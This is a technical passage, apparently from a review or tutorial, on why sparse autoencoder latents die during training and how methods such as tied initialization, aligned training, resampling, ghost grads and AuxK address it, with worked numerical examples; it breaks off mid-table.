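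When a single direction causes the problem, removing it is a gentler fix. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied ten language models in which one direction carries 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. In GPT-2, where the share is 97%, 2,962 of 3,072 latents were alive after training, even though the variance looks more concentrated than in Evo1. The direction's share comes from enormous values on a few tokens, and the remaining directions determine which latents fire on all the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text cuts the share from 97% to 3%. A high variance share in raw activations therefore does not always mean that many latents will die.

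Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant component from each activation, train the autoencoder on what is left, and add the component back to the output. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this raised the number of live latents from 5,098 to 7,638 out of 14,336. They counted a latent as alive only if it fired on more than about one token in a thousand, so many of the others probably fired rarely rather than never. With the same number of active coefficients, removing the component cut the error in the remaining directions by 38% and also lowered the total error. Whitening cut the error in those directions by 39% but made the total error 2.4 times as large.

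## Starting the encoder parallel to the decoder

Centering and whitening help a latent fire, but it can still die if what it writes doesn't reduce the reconstruction error, because training then lowers its value until it stops firing. This is a serious risk when the encoder and decoder directions are initialized independently at random. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.04, so each latent starts out writing a pattern unrelated to the one it detects.

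Tied initialization removes this mismatch. The researcher draws a random decoder direction $v_i$ for each latent and copies it to the encoder, so that $w_i = c\,v_i$ for some positive number $c$. In matrix terms, the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, up to a scale factor. Training then updates the two directions separately.

### A matched and an unmatched latent

Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the autoencoder has a single ReLU latent and no biases. The encoder direction is (0.5, 0), and the two inputs are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The latent fires on both with a value of 0.4. If it did not fire, the squared error would be 1 on each input. The table compares a decoder direction parallel to the encoder with a perpendicular one. The last column shows the upward push on the pre-activation, $2(r \cdot v_i)$.

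| Decoder direction | Input | Output | Squared error | Upward push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), matched | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.4, 0) | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0), matched | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.4, 0) | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1), unmatched | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.4) | 0.68 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1), unmatched | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, 0.4) | 1.64 | −2.0 |

The matched latent cuts the error almost in half before any training. Both inputs push its value up, so it fires more strongly after the next update. With a sparsity penalty of 0.5, the net push is still upward, at 0.3, and the value settles at 0.55.

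The unmatched latent reduces the error on one input but increases it by more on the other. The average error rises from 1 to 1.16, and the average push is −0.8, or −1.3 with the penalty. Training turns the latent's decoder towards the encoder direction, because the average reconstruction error points that way. But the decoder's updates shrink as the latent's value falls, so the latent may stop firing before the two align.

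The same result holds in any number of dimensions. For a single latent with a decoder direction of length one, the push is

$$2\,(r \cdot v_i) = 2\,(v_i \cdot x - z_i)$$

If the latent is matched, $z_i = c\,(v_i \cdot x)$ whenever it fires, so the push is $2(1-c)(v_i \cdot x)$, which is positive as long as $c$ is below 1. If the decoder is instead perpendicular to the encoder and the activations are spread evenly around zero, $v_i \cdot x$ averages zero over the inputs that make the latent fire. The average push is then the average of $-2z_i$, which is negative, so the latent declines even without a penalty.

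Initializing the encoder parallel to the decoder doesn't replace centering the input. Simon and colleagues showed that a large mean offset keeps some latents inactive from the start, and a matched decoder doesn't help those latents.

### Two recipes and one ablation

Anthropic and OpenAI published the method within months of each other in 2024. In Anthropic's April recipe, the decoder directions start out random, all with the same length (usually about 0.1), and the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI use decoder directions of length one, start the input bias at the geometric median of a data sample, and cite Anthropic's recipe as concurrent work.

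Anthropic did not test the tied start separately from the recipe's other changes. Gao and colleagues did, using dictionaries for GPT-2 small with about 128,000 latents, 32 of them firing per token, and found that it substantially reduced reconstruction error. In a separate experiment, they attributed most of their reduction in dead latents to the tied start and AuxK together.

The reconstruction experiment also tested the length of the encoder directions. Gao and colleagues had scaled these so that the reconstructions started out as long as the inputs. The right scaling factor depends on how much the $k$ selected decoder directions overlap. If they are perpendicular, the length of their sum grows with $\sqrt{k}$, so the factor is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. If they all point the same way, it is $1/k$. The scaling made no difference when the encoder started parallel to the decoder, and made the results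 slightly worse when it didn't.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which trained TopK autoencoders on embeddings of scientific abstracts, also found that the initial length of the encoder directions made little difference. This is probably because TopK keeps the latents with the largest activations, and multiplying every encoder direction by the same number doesn't change which ones those are. It changes only the length of the output, which training can correct quickly.

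Scale matters more for ReLU, where about half of the latents fire at the start. If the $n$ encoder and decoder directions all have length $\rho$, the first reconstruction is on average

$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{n\rho^2}{2d}\,x$$

With $\rho = 0.1$ and $d = 768$, a dictionary of 131,072 latents starts with an output of about $0.85x$, which is close to ideal. With a million latents, the output starts near $6.5x$, and the squared error is more than 30 times what it would be if no latent fired. Training then pushes the matched latents down instead of up, because together they overshoot the input.

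This fits Anthropic's report that the initial reconstruction loss in the April recipe grew with dictionary size. Anthropic thought this might cause problems for large dictionaries and wrote that the initialization "likely needs improvement". The January 2025 recipe multiplies the copied encoder weights by $d/n$, which cancels the growth.

Tied initialization is still used. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* randomly initializes the encoder first and then copies its weights to the decoder, so each latent's encoder and decoder directions again start out parallel.

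### Tied at the start or tied throughout

Some earlier autoencoders kept the encoder and decoder identical throughout training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used a single matrix for both, with each row held at length one. They did this because they expected the same direction to detect and define a feature, and because sharing the matrix halves the memory and leaves no doubt about which direction to interpret. They saw no loss of performance on the residual stream but some on MLP activations.

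Permanent tying is limiting because a good detector often has to differ from the direction it detects. Suppose two features have the directions $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and an input contains only the second, at strength 1. If the first latent's encoder equals $v_1$, its pre-activation is 0.6 even though the first feature is absent. An encoder direction of $(1, -0.75)$ avoids this, since it gives 1 on $v_1$ and $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$ on $v_2$. Training can find such a direction only if the encoder can diverge from the decoder, which a tied start allows because the two are equal only at the first step.

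*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) later found that permanent tying worsened reconstruction on the residual stream, where Cunningham and colleagues had seen no loss. Dictionary size may explain the difference, because larger dictionaries have more overlapping directions and so more false alarms to avoid. Brzozowski and Chung used 16,384 latents, about 21 times the width of the activations in the smaller of their two models. Cunningham and colleagues ran their main interpretability comparison with dictionaries only twice as wide as the activations. Brzozowski and Chung also found that permanent tying reduced the number of dead latents, so there is a trade-off between better reconstruction and fewer dead latents.

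Better reconstruction may not be the right goal, however. In a comment on *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, one of Cunningham's co-authors argued against making the encoder as expressive as possible. He noted that Anthropic had tried a more powerful method of finding sparse codes, which achieved lower error at the same sparsity but worked less well than ordinary autoencoders. This is a reasonable argument against judging an encoder by its error alone, but it doesn't show that permanently tied latents are easier to interpret.

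### Starting directions taken from data

A tied start works with any set of directions, and random ones are not necessarily the best. Anthropic's Data Point Initialization, published in October 2025, builds the directions from real activations:

1. Pick $n$ activations at random, one for each latent, and subtract their mean.
2. Mix each one with a random vector. For autoencoders, Anthropic used 80% data and 20% noise.
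3. Use the results as the encoder directions and copy them to the decoder.

Like the subspace method for attention outputs, this places latents where the activations vary. OSU NLP Group's *Datapoint Initialization*, a page of software documentation, says the benefit is that every latent gets a patch of input space where it "wins" and receives some gradient.

Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that had gone through only the first stage of training. In the largest autoencoder, with 524,000 latents, L0 fell by about 17% and reconstruction error fell by about 4%. Improving both at once is convincing because one can normally be traded for the other. But Anthropic didn't report the number of dead latents, so the effect on them is unknown.

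Random sampling favours common features. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*, Pierre Peigné proposed an earlier version of the method for artificial data and warned that rare features are hard to reach this way unless the sample includes them. A feature present on one token in 10 million would probably be missing from a sample of 524,000. A latent could still learn that feature later, but without a head start.

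### Starting with 10,000 latents firing

The initial offsets $b_i$ also affect which latents survive. In the January 2025 recipe, Anthropic sets them so that each latent fires on a fraction $10{,}000/n$ of inputs, so about 10,000 latents fire on each input on average, whatever the dictionary size.

For a dictionary of a million latents, the fraction is 1%. To set one latent's offset, the researcher takes the dot product of its encoder direction with each activation in a sample of, say, 100,000, and finds the 1,000th largest result. If this is 0.02 and the latent's threshold is 0.10, an offset of 0.08 raises that result to the threshold, so the latent initially fires on the top 1% of the sample.

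Frequent firing protects latents because it gives all of them regular gradient while they are still learning. Anthropic trains on batches of 32,768 tokens, so each latent in this example fires about 330 times in the first batch. If the finished autoencoder has an L0 of 100, its average latent fires only about 3 times per batch. A latent that starts at this final rate gets about a hundredth as many examples to learn from, and one unlucky update can stop it from firing for much longer.

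A dense start also makes the first reconstructions more accurate if the decoder is tied to the encoder. Suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions and are spread evenly in all directions. Of a million random latent directions, the 10,000 that best match a given input have an average cosine similarity of only 0.042 with it. If these 10,000 latents each contribute a vector of length one, the sum has a component of about 420 along the input and only about 100 perpendicular to it, because the perpendicular parts mostly cancel. The sum therefore has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the input. If only the 64 best-matched latents fire, the components are 4 and 8, and the similarity is 0.45. With an untied decoder, the output would be essentially random in both cases.

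As the sparsity penalty rises, the number of firing latents can fall gradually while each latent specialises. The rule is meant for large dictionaries. With 16,384 latents, it would make each one fire on 61% of inputs, and with fewer than 10,000 it would give a firing rate above 100%.

Anthropic wrote that "we think this initialization is important for avoiding dead features", but did not publish a test of it. Stevens describes the rule in *Training SAEs*, a page of practical advice last updated in November 2025, but says he starts the offsets at ordinary random values instead. Dense starts undid the benefit of subspace initialization on attention outputs, and they might also undo the benefit of directions taken from data.

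### Keeping the two directions related during training

Aligned training is a compromise between tying the encoder to the decoder only at the start and tying them permanently. Brzozowski and Chung define a latent's alignment score as the inner product $w_i \cdot v_i$ of its encoder and decoder vectors. In published autoencoders for three language models, the scores formed two clusters, with many latents around 1 and a substantial fraction near zero. The latents near zero detect and write nearly perpendicular directions. In one autoencoder, a latent's score had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely it matched a latent in a larger, separately trained dictionary, and 0.32 with its automated interpretability rating.

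When a single latent has to reconstruct an input $x = s\,v_i$, a feature of strength $s$, without any offset, its value is $w_i \cdot x = s\,(w_i \cdot v_i)$. The output equals the input only if $w_i \cdot v_i = 1$, which justifies a score of 1.

The method enforces this score for every latent at every step. It trains a free vector $A_i$ in place of the encoder direction and calculates the encoder from it:

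$$w_i = A_i + \frac{1 - A_i \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}\, v_i$$

The added term corrects the part of $A_i$ along the decoder direction and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. For $v_i = (1, 0)$ and $A_i = (0.3, -0.75)$, the correction is 0.7 and the encoder becomes $(1, -0.75)$. This direction avoided the false alarm in the earlier example, and permanent tying would not have allowed it.

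Brzozowski and Chung trained dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens. With 4,000 latents, about 20% were dead in the standard ReLU autoencoders and almost none in the aligned ones. They report the same effect for TopK and BatchTopK with 65,000 latents on Gemma, and in a longer run of 500 million tokens. The aligned ReLU autoencoders also reconstructed their inputs better than the standard ones at all three sizes.

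The baseline is rather weak. A fifth of its latents died in a small dictionary, even though it used Anthropic's newer form of the sparsity penalty and raised the penalty gradually. Anthropic had reported less than 1% dead latents with similar measures in much larger dictionaries. The runs of 50 million tokens lasted only about 24,000 steps, compared with Anthropic's default of 200,000, and the learning rate was six times higher. Both may have contributed to the deaths. The training details do not specify how the baseline encoders were initialized, so it is also unclear how much the constraint adds to a tied initialization.

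The constraint prevents the sparsity penalty from shrinking a latent's response to its own decoder direction, which is one way latents die. Brzozowski and Chung say that the method eliminates dead latents "structurally", but the constraint does not guarantee that a latent fires. The offset $b_i$ is still free, and a sufficiently negative one keeps a latent from firing even when its alignment score is exactly 1.

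The constraint could make ReLU latents less accurate when they need a negative offset to screen out weak false positives. With an offset of −0.5, a feature of strength 1 that scores 1 produces an output of only 0.5. An unconstrained encoder could correct this by raising the score to 1.5, but an aligned one can't. Lengthening the decoder doesn't help, because the encoder must then shrink to keep their product at 1. The reconstruction results suggest that the constraint's benefits outweighed this loss of accuracy in these experiments.

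Results were less favourable on a test of how well the latents separate a concept from a misleading one that tends to occur with it, such as profession from gender. On Gemma with 65,000 latents, standard training did slightly better when about 110 or fewer latents fired per token, and aligned training did better above that. This could matter in practice because many autoencoders are meant to operate in the sparser range.

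Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the benefits persist in larger models. The largest dictionary they tested is about 500 times smaller than the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary in which most latents were dead.

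## Resampling dead latents

Resampling gives dead latents new weights during training, whereas centering, warm-up and tied initialization are meant to stop latents from dying. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) introduced resampling for autoencoders trained on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. Later versions differ mainly in which latents they replace and where the new weights come from.

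### The original procedure

Bricken and colleagues trained for 1 million steps on batches of 8,192 activations and resampled four times:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on a random sample of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw one input with these probabilities, scale it to length one and use it as the new decoder direction.
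5. Use the same direction for the encoder, but with 0.2 times the average encoder length of the live latents. Set the offset $b_i$ to zero.
6. Reset the values that Adam has stored for every changed weight.

If input $j$ has loss $\ell_j$ and the live latents' encoder directions have average length $\bar{w}$, steps 3 to 5 amount to

$$P(j) = \frac{\ell_j^2}{\sum_m \ell_m^2}, \qquad v_i = \frac{x_j}{\lVert x_j \rVert}, \qquad w_i = 0.2\,\bar{w}\,v_i, \qquad b_i = 0$$

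The window of 12,500 steps covers about 102 million activations, ten times the usual window for language models. A latent that fires on one token in 10 million would fire about ten times in that window, so resampling rarely overwrites a working latent. Resampling rounds are 25,000 steps apart, so new latents have 12,500 steps to start firing before the next count begins.

The draw favours inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, because a new latent can improve those reconstructions the most. Squaring the loss strengthens this effect, so an input with twice the loss is four times as likely to be drawn.

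The short encoder and zero offset make the new latent fire only weakly, on inputs similar to the one it came from. Bricken and colleagues call this reset "crucial" because it limits interference with the rest of the network. The offset also has to change because the old one may be so negative that the latent would not fire whatever its new direction.

Adam's stored averages come from the gradients of the old weights. If they were kept, the average gradient could push the new weights in an irrelevant direction, and the average squared gradient could give the wrong step size. With Adam's usual settings, both averages have almost vanished after 12,500 steps in which the latent doesn't fire. Resetting them matters more in versions with a shorter window, because 37% of the average squared gradient is left after 1,000 steps.

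If Adam's moving averages are set to zero but its step counter is not reset, a resampled latent's first update is about 3.2 times the learning rate. The same is true of any latent that fires after a long period of inactivity. This large first update is a good reason to lower the learning rate after each round of resampling and warm it up again.

### One round on four inputs

Suppose the activations have two dimensions, all biases are zero, and the loss is only the squared reconstruction error. One live latent has (1, 0) as both its encoder and decoder direction, so it reproduces the first entry of each input and ignores the second. Another latent is dead.

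| Input | Output | Loss | Loss squared | Probability of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (6, 1) | (6, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| B = (5, 2) | (5, 0) | 4 | 16 | 4.5% |
| C = (4, 3) | (4, 0) | 9 | 81 | 22.9% |
| D = (3, 4) | (3, 0) | 16 | 256 | 72.3% |

The most likely draw is D, which has length 5, so the new decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8). The live encoder has length 1, so the new encoder has length 0.2 and equals (0.12, 0.16). On D, the new latent's value is $0.12 \times 3 + 0.16 \times 4 = 1$, which adds (0.6, 0.8) to the output. The loss on D falls from 16 to 10.6, and the total over the four inputs falls from 30 to 18.2.

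With a full-length encoder, the new latent would have a value of 5 on D and the output would be (6, 4). The second entry would be right, but the first would be twice what it should be, and the total loss would rise to 41.8. The first entry is doubled because the new direction copies the whole input, including the part the live latent already reconstructs. The short encoder keeps this double counting small until training can correct it.

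*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) instead copies only the part of an input that the reconstruction misses. On D, the missing part is (0, 4), so the new direction would be (0, 1), and even a full-length encoder would then reconstruct all four inputs exactly. The method still uses a short encoder, of length 0.1. It draws the inputs uniformly, so it no longer favors badly reconstructed ones.

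A short encoder works well with ReLU, where any positive value produces a gradient, but it can fail with TopK. If only one latent could fire per input in the example, the resampled latent would never fire, because its value on D would be 1 against the live latent's 3, and the gap would be larger on the other three inputs. A larger $k$ makes it easier for a resampled latent to fire, but anyone who copies the factor of 0.2 into a TopK autoencoder should check that the new latents do fire.

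### Loss spikes, duplicates and repeat deaths

Bricken and colleagues report that resampling causes spikes in the loss, and that resampling too often makes training diverge. A spike can occur even with short encoders. In the example, if five dead latents all draw D, their outputs add up to that of one full-length latent, and the total loss rises to 41.8. When more latents are dead, more of them are likely to draw similar inputs in the same round. This may be why *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) turns resampling off when more than 80% of latents are dead.

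Exact duplicates also waste capacity permanently in a ReLU autoencoder, because two latents with the same weights and Adam values get the same gradient at every step and never separate. In the example, two dead latents have a 58% chance of drawing the same input. Identical draws are much less likely among 819,200 inputs, but near-duplicates don't become much rarer, because many of the high-loss inputs may come from one kind of text that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly.

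*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* always uses the input with the largest residual in a batch of 256, rather than just making poorly reconstructed inputs more likely to be chosen. All latents replaced at the same step therefore start from the same input. They still differ because each latent can use only its own fixed subset of the dimensions, and the method keeps only that part of the residual.

If new latents take their directions from uncentred inputs, a mean offset makes near-duplicate latents almost unavoidable. Two typical activations then have a cosine similarity of about $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$, where $\gamma$ is the outlier severity. At $\gamma = 5$ the similarity is 0.96, so the new latents would nearly all point towards the mean. Subtracting the mean before scaling the inputs to length one avoids this duplication.

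Simon and colleagues make the broader criticism that resampling and auxiliary losses treat dead latents as a problem of training dynamics: "the features are stuck, so push them". If latents die because of the shape of the activations, resampling the latents doesn't remove the cause.

Bricken and colleagues found that more latents die when the learning rate is too high, the batches are too small, the data are repetitive or training is too long. A resampled latent faces the same conditions as the one it replaced, and because its initial values are small, a few bad updates can stop it from activating. One informal report found that only 10% to 20% of latents were alive in dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained with Anthropic's scheme. Anthropic reported in January 2024 that over half the latents in its very large autoencoders could be dead despite resampling.

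In the original schedule, latents resampled in the last round have 900,000 steps to learn, but any latent that dies during those steps stays dead. A later final round would resample more of the dead latents but leave them less time to become useful. It would also make the final dead fraction misleadingly low, because even before it has learned anything, a newly resampled latent fires on inputs like the one used to initialize it.

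### The very rare latents that resampling misses

The autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, called A/1, had 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 (4%) did not fire on any of 100 million examples. Another 292 (7%) fired on fewer than one in a million and had other unusual properties.

In another of their autoencoders, the latents' firing rates formed two clusters, one around 1 in 100,000 tokens and the other around 1 in 10 million. Almost all latents in the more active cluster were interpretable, and almost none in the less active cluster were. Bricken and colleagues describe some of the rarely firing latents as "de facto dead". Their resampling procedure would hardly ever replace these latents, because each would still fire about ten times in the 12,500-step window. An autoencoder with a low fraction of dead latents can therefore still waste much of its capacity.

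In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda tried to replace these latents too. Every 120 million tokens, he reset any latent that fired on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens. He accepted that this would also stop the autoencoder from learning rare features. His resets were simpler than Anthropic's because he gave the latents new random weights instead of directions taken from badly reconstructed inputs.

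He found no dead latents, but about 60% of the 16,384 latents fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens. The encoder directions of these rare latents were almost parallel, and 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average direction. On one input, 95% of them fired together. With all of them removed, the reconstruction preserved 91% of the language model's performance, down from 92%.

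Nanda also trained an autoencoder whose weights were constrained to be perpendicular to the shared direction, but another cluster of rare latents formed around a different direction.

Nanda suggested that his simpler resets might explain why he found so many more rare latents than the 7% in A/1. This is possible, but the two figures are not directly comparable because his cutoff for a rare latent was 100 times higher than Anthropic's. By the end of training, most of his rare latents fired on between 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 10,000 tokens, so almost none of them would have counted as rare under Anthropic's cutoff.

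A bug in Nanda's runs also let the decoder directions change length, which he thought might have affected other results. In a follow-up on a two-layer model with the same settings, few latents fired very rarely, though some were dead. That run used the MLP's output instead of its neurons, so the number of rare latents may depend on the model or the activations used, as well as on how the resets work.

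A comment below Nanda's post argues, like Anthropic's February 2024 note, that the rare latents are still dying. One piece of evidence is the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors. In Anthropic's autoencoder, this is close to 1 for ordinary latents but spread widely around zero for rare ones. Nanda's rare latents show the same pattern. However, they lack the unusually negative offsets that one might expect of dying latents and that Anthropic's rare latents have.

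After about 1.6 billion of the 2 billion training tokens, Nanda saw the rare latents begin to fire more often, until their firing rate rose above the threshold below which latents were reset. Dying latents should fire less and less often. The repeated resets had kept interrupting the latents, so this doesn't refute the explanation that they were dying, but that explanation doesn't predict it either.

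Latents that fire very rarely also appear without an L1 penalty. *SynthSAEBench* found them in BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 15, despite an auxiliary loss meant to revive dead latents. They fired occasionally, but far less than once per window. The paper takes this as a sign that the autoencoders had settled into poor local minima, solutions that small changes to the weights can't improve.

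### How much resampling helps

Bricken and colleagues say that their procedure gave a lower loss than resetting dead latents to random weights or not resampling at all, and produced more latents in the interpretable cluster. They warn that the evidence for their training choices is anecdotal, because they adopted them at different times and didn't run rigorous comparisons.

The informal one-layer experiments in which resampling came second only to dictionary width support both claims. After each round of resampling, the autoencoder's output preserved noticeably more of the language model's performance. L0, the average number of latents firing per token, jumped at the same time, then fell back to slightly above its earlier level. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, resetting dead latents to random weights preserved much less performance than Anthropic's version, while L0 was only slightly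 lower. This is the best evidence that the new direction matters. Most of these short runs, though, ended before the rounds planned for steps 75,000 and 100,000.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested resampling on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. It compared two autoencoders, each with 131,072 latents and trained for 30,000 steps, one normally and the other with resampling after step 5,000. The second reached a lower final loss. The paper's theory links dead latents to partial minima, points where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone does not lower the loss. Resampling can move a latent away from such a point because it replaces both at once.

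The GPT-2 baselines that Gao and colleagues resampled four times had few dead latents. These baselines included ReLU, gated and ProLU autoencoders (ProLU is similar to JumpReLU). There was no matching run without resampling, so we can't tell how much of this result is due to resampling.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also doesn't isolate the effect of resampling. JumpReLU autoencoders and Matryoshka autoencoders (which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered known features much better under modified training recipes that included resampling, but those recipes also changed the learning rate schedule and the sparsity settings. Even so, they recovered fewer features than the paper's own method.

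### Who still resamples

In January 2024, Anthropic replaced resampling with ghost grads, an auxiliary loss. It reported that ghost grads worked at least as well for the same number of live latents, though they did worse than resampling in a later replication. Ghost grads roughly doubled the computation, but Anthropic considered this worthwhile because a smaller autoencoder with nearly all its latents alive could need less computation than a large one with half its latents dead. By April it had dropped both methods because its new training recipe left so few latents dead.

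Many later projects followed OpenAI in using AuxK instead of resampling. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216 by adding an auxiliary loss of this kind. An auxiliary loss also avoids the loss spikes caused by abruptly overwriting a dead latent's weights, since it adjusts them gradually.

Some researchers still resample, mostly in fairly small dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) resamples latents in a TopK autoencoder with 3,072 latents, trained on a model of patient records. It checks for dead latents every 500 steps, 50 times as often as Bricken and colleagues did, and counts a latent as dead if it hasn't activated for 1,000 steps. It takes the new weights from the inputs with the highest loss in the current batch, which is simpler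 than drawing from a large sample but makes the new latents more likely to copy a few unusual inputs.

*SPARC* (2025), a method for training one set of latents across several models, uses both AuxK and replacement. It replaces any latent that fires on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs for more than 1,000 consecutive steps. Many useful latents in language models fire less often than that, so applying this rule there would erase them before they finished training.

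## Auxiliary losses that give dead latents a gradient

A dead latent normally gets no gradient because its activation function has zero slope wherever the latent doesn't fire. An auxiliary loss adds a term to the training loss that uses a second function of the latent's pre-activation, one whose slope isn't zero there. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust the latent's existing weights, whereas resampling overwrites them in one step.

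### Ghost grads

Anthropic introduced ghost grads in January 2024, in a short note by Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton. The method counts a latent as dead after 2 million tokens without a firing and adds these steps to each training update:

1. Compute the reconstruction and its error $r$ as usual.
2. Run the autoencoder again with only the dead latents, using an exponential in place of the ReLU, so that latent $i$ has the value $e^{a_i}$.
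3. Scale the combined output to half the length of $r$.
4. Take the squared distance between this scaled output and $r$.
5. Rescale that distance to equal the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

If $D$ is the set of dead latents, this amounts to

$$q = \sum_{i \in D} e^{a_i}\, v_i, \qquad s = \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{2\,\lVert q \rVert}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} = c\,\lVert r - s\,q \rVert^2$$

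where $c$ does the rescaling in step 5. Training treats $s$ and $c$ as constants. If $c$ could vary, the added term would always equal the ordinary loss, and dead latents would get no gradient from it. With $c$ and $s$ fixed, a dead latent's pre-activation gets the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}}}{\partial a_i} = -2\,c\,s\,e^{a_i}\,(r - s\,q)\cdot v_i$$

The factor $e^{a_i}$ stands where the ReLU's slope of zero used to be.

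An exponential is always positive and always rising, so a dead latent can contribute more only if its pre-activation goes up. Anthropic argues that this, together with a ghost output shorter than the error, tends to produce a gradient that raises pre-activations. The argument holds only if the ghost output already points roughly the right way. Suppose all the dead pre-activations rise by the same small amount $\delta$. The squared distance then changes by

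$$-\lVert r \rVert^2\left(\cos\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\delta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $q$ and $r$. A general rise lowers the loss only if that angle is under 60 degrees. Randomly oriented dead latents produce an output nearly perpendicular to the error, so at first the gradient lowers their pre-activations on average and raises only those of latents that happen to match. The decoder directions also get gradient, and the balance can shift as they turn towards the error.

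The exponential also gives more weight to dead latents that are close to firing, so one with a pre-activation of −1 gets about 150 times the weight of one at −6. The scaling in step 3 cancels any drop that all the dead latents share, so only latents well below the other dead ones should lose their signal. A large mean offset spreads the pre-activations widely, which would leave many latents that far below the others.

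Anthropic found that ghost grads left very few dead latents, and often none. It later added a notice to the note saying that its views on the method had changed. *A note on ghost grads* warns that several independent implementations mistakenly add the decoder's bias to the ghost output. The ordinary reconstruction already contains that bias, so the dead latents must cancel the extra copy before they can fit the error.

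### AuxK

OpenAI's version, AuxK, appeared in June 2024. Gao and colleagues describe it as similar to ghost grads, but it needs neither the exponential nor the fixed output length. On each token it takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations and adds up what they would write. With $S$ for this set, the total loss is

$$\hat{r} = \sum_{i \in S} a_i\, v_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert^2$$

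The number of latents in $S$, called $k_{\text{aux}}$, is a power of two close to half the width of the activation, typically 512. The weight $\alpha$ is usually 1/32, and a latent counts as dead after 10 million tokens. For a latent in $S$, the added term gives the gradients

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}}{\partial v_i} = -2\,\alpha\,a_i\,(r - \hat{r}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,\alpha\,\big((r - \hat{r})\cdot v_i\big)\,(x - b_{\text{pre}})$$

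The encoder direction moves towards inputs where the decoder direction matches what is still missing from the reconstruction, and away from inputs where the decoder direction increases the error.

AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation in a training step, whereas ghost grads roughly double it. AuxK reuses the pre-activations the encoder has already computed and decodes only a few hundred latents. In a large sparse autoencoder, computing those pre-activations takes more compute than any other part of the step.

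Gao and colleagues normalise the auxiliary loss separately for each token because the size of the error changes during training. At large scale the loss was occasionally NaN (not a number), and they set it to zero when this happened to keep the run from collapsing.

They found that training was not very sensitive to $k_{\text{aux}}$ or $\alpha$. Adam's rescaling of gradients is a likely reason for the insensitivity to $\alpha$. A dead latent's own weights get gradient only from AuxK, so once earlier gradients have decayed out of Adam's running averages, the factor $\alpha = 1/32$ cancels and the latent moves at nearly the full learning rate.

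Implementations differ in whether the auxiliary loss can also change the live latents. If gradient flows through $r$, training can lower the auxiliary loss by adjusting the live latents to suit the dead ones. *SynthSAEBench* blocks this by treating $r$ as a fixed target. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* restricts the direct gradient to the selected dead latents and the input bias, though changes to that bias can still shift every latent's pre-activation at later steps.

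*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) extends the method to cross-layer transcoders. These networks predict the outputs of a model's layers, and their latents can write to several layers. The method ranks the dead latents of all layers together, and each selected latent gets a gradient from the error in every layer it writes to.

### One AuxK step on three dead latents

Suppose the activations have two dimensions, the biases are zero and only one latent can fire per input. The live latent has (1, 0) as both its encoder and decoder direction. On the input $x = (3, 2)$ its value is 3, the output is (3, 0) and the error is $r = (0, 2)$. There are three dead latents, each with an encoder vector half as long as its decoder vector. AuxK selects all three and sets negative pre-activations to zero.

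The combined output of latents A and B is (0.48, 0.64), so $r - \hat{r}$ is (−0.48, 1.36) and the squared auxiliary error falls from 4 to 2.08. The table shows the upward push on each pre-activation, $2(r - \hat{r})\cdot v_i$, before multiplying by the weight $\alpha$. The last column gives the pre-activation on the same input after one step of plain gradient descent on the encoder, with the learning rate times $\alpha$ equal to 0.05.

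| Latent | Decoder direction | Pre-activation | Upward push | Pre-activation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 2.8 |
| B | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.6 | −2.40 | −1.0 |
| C | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

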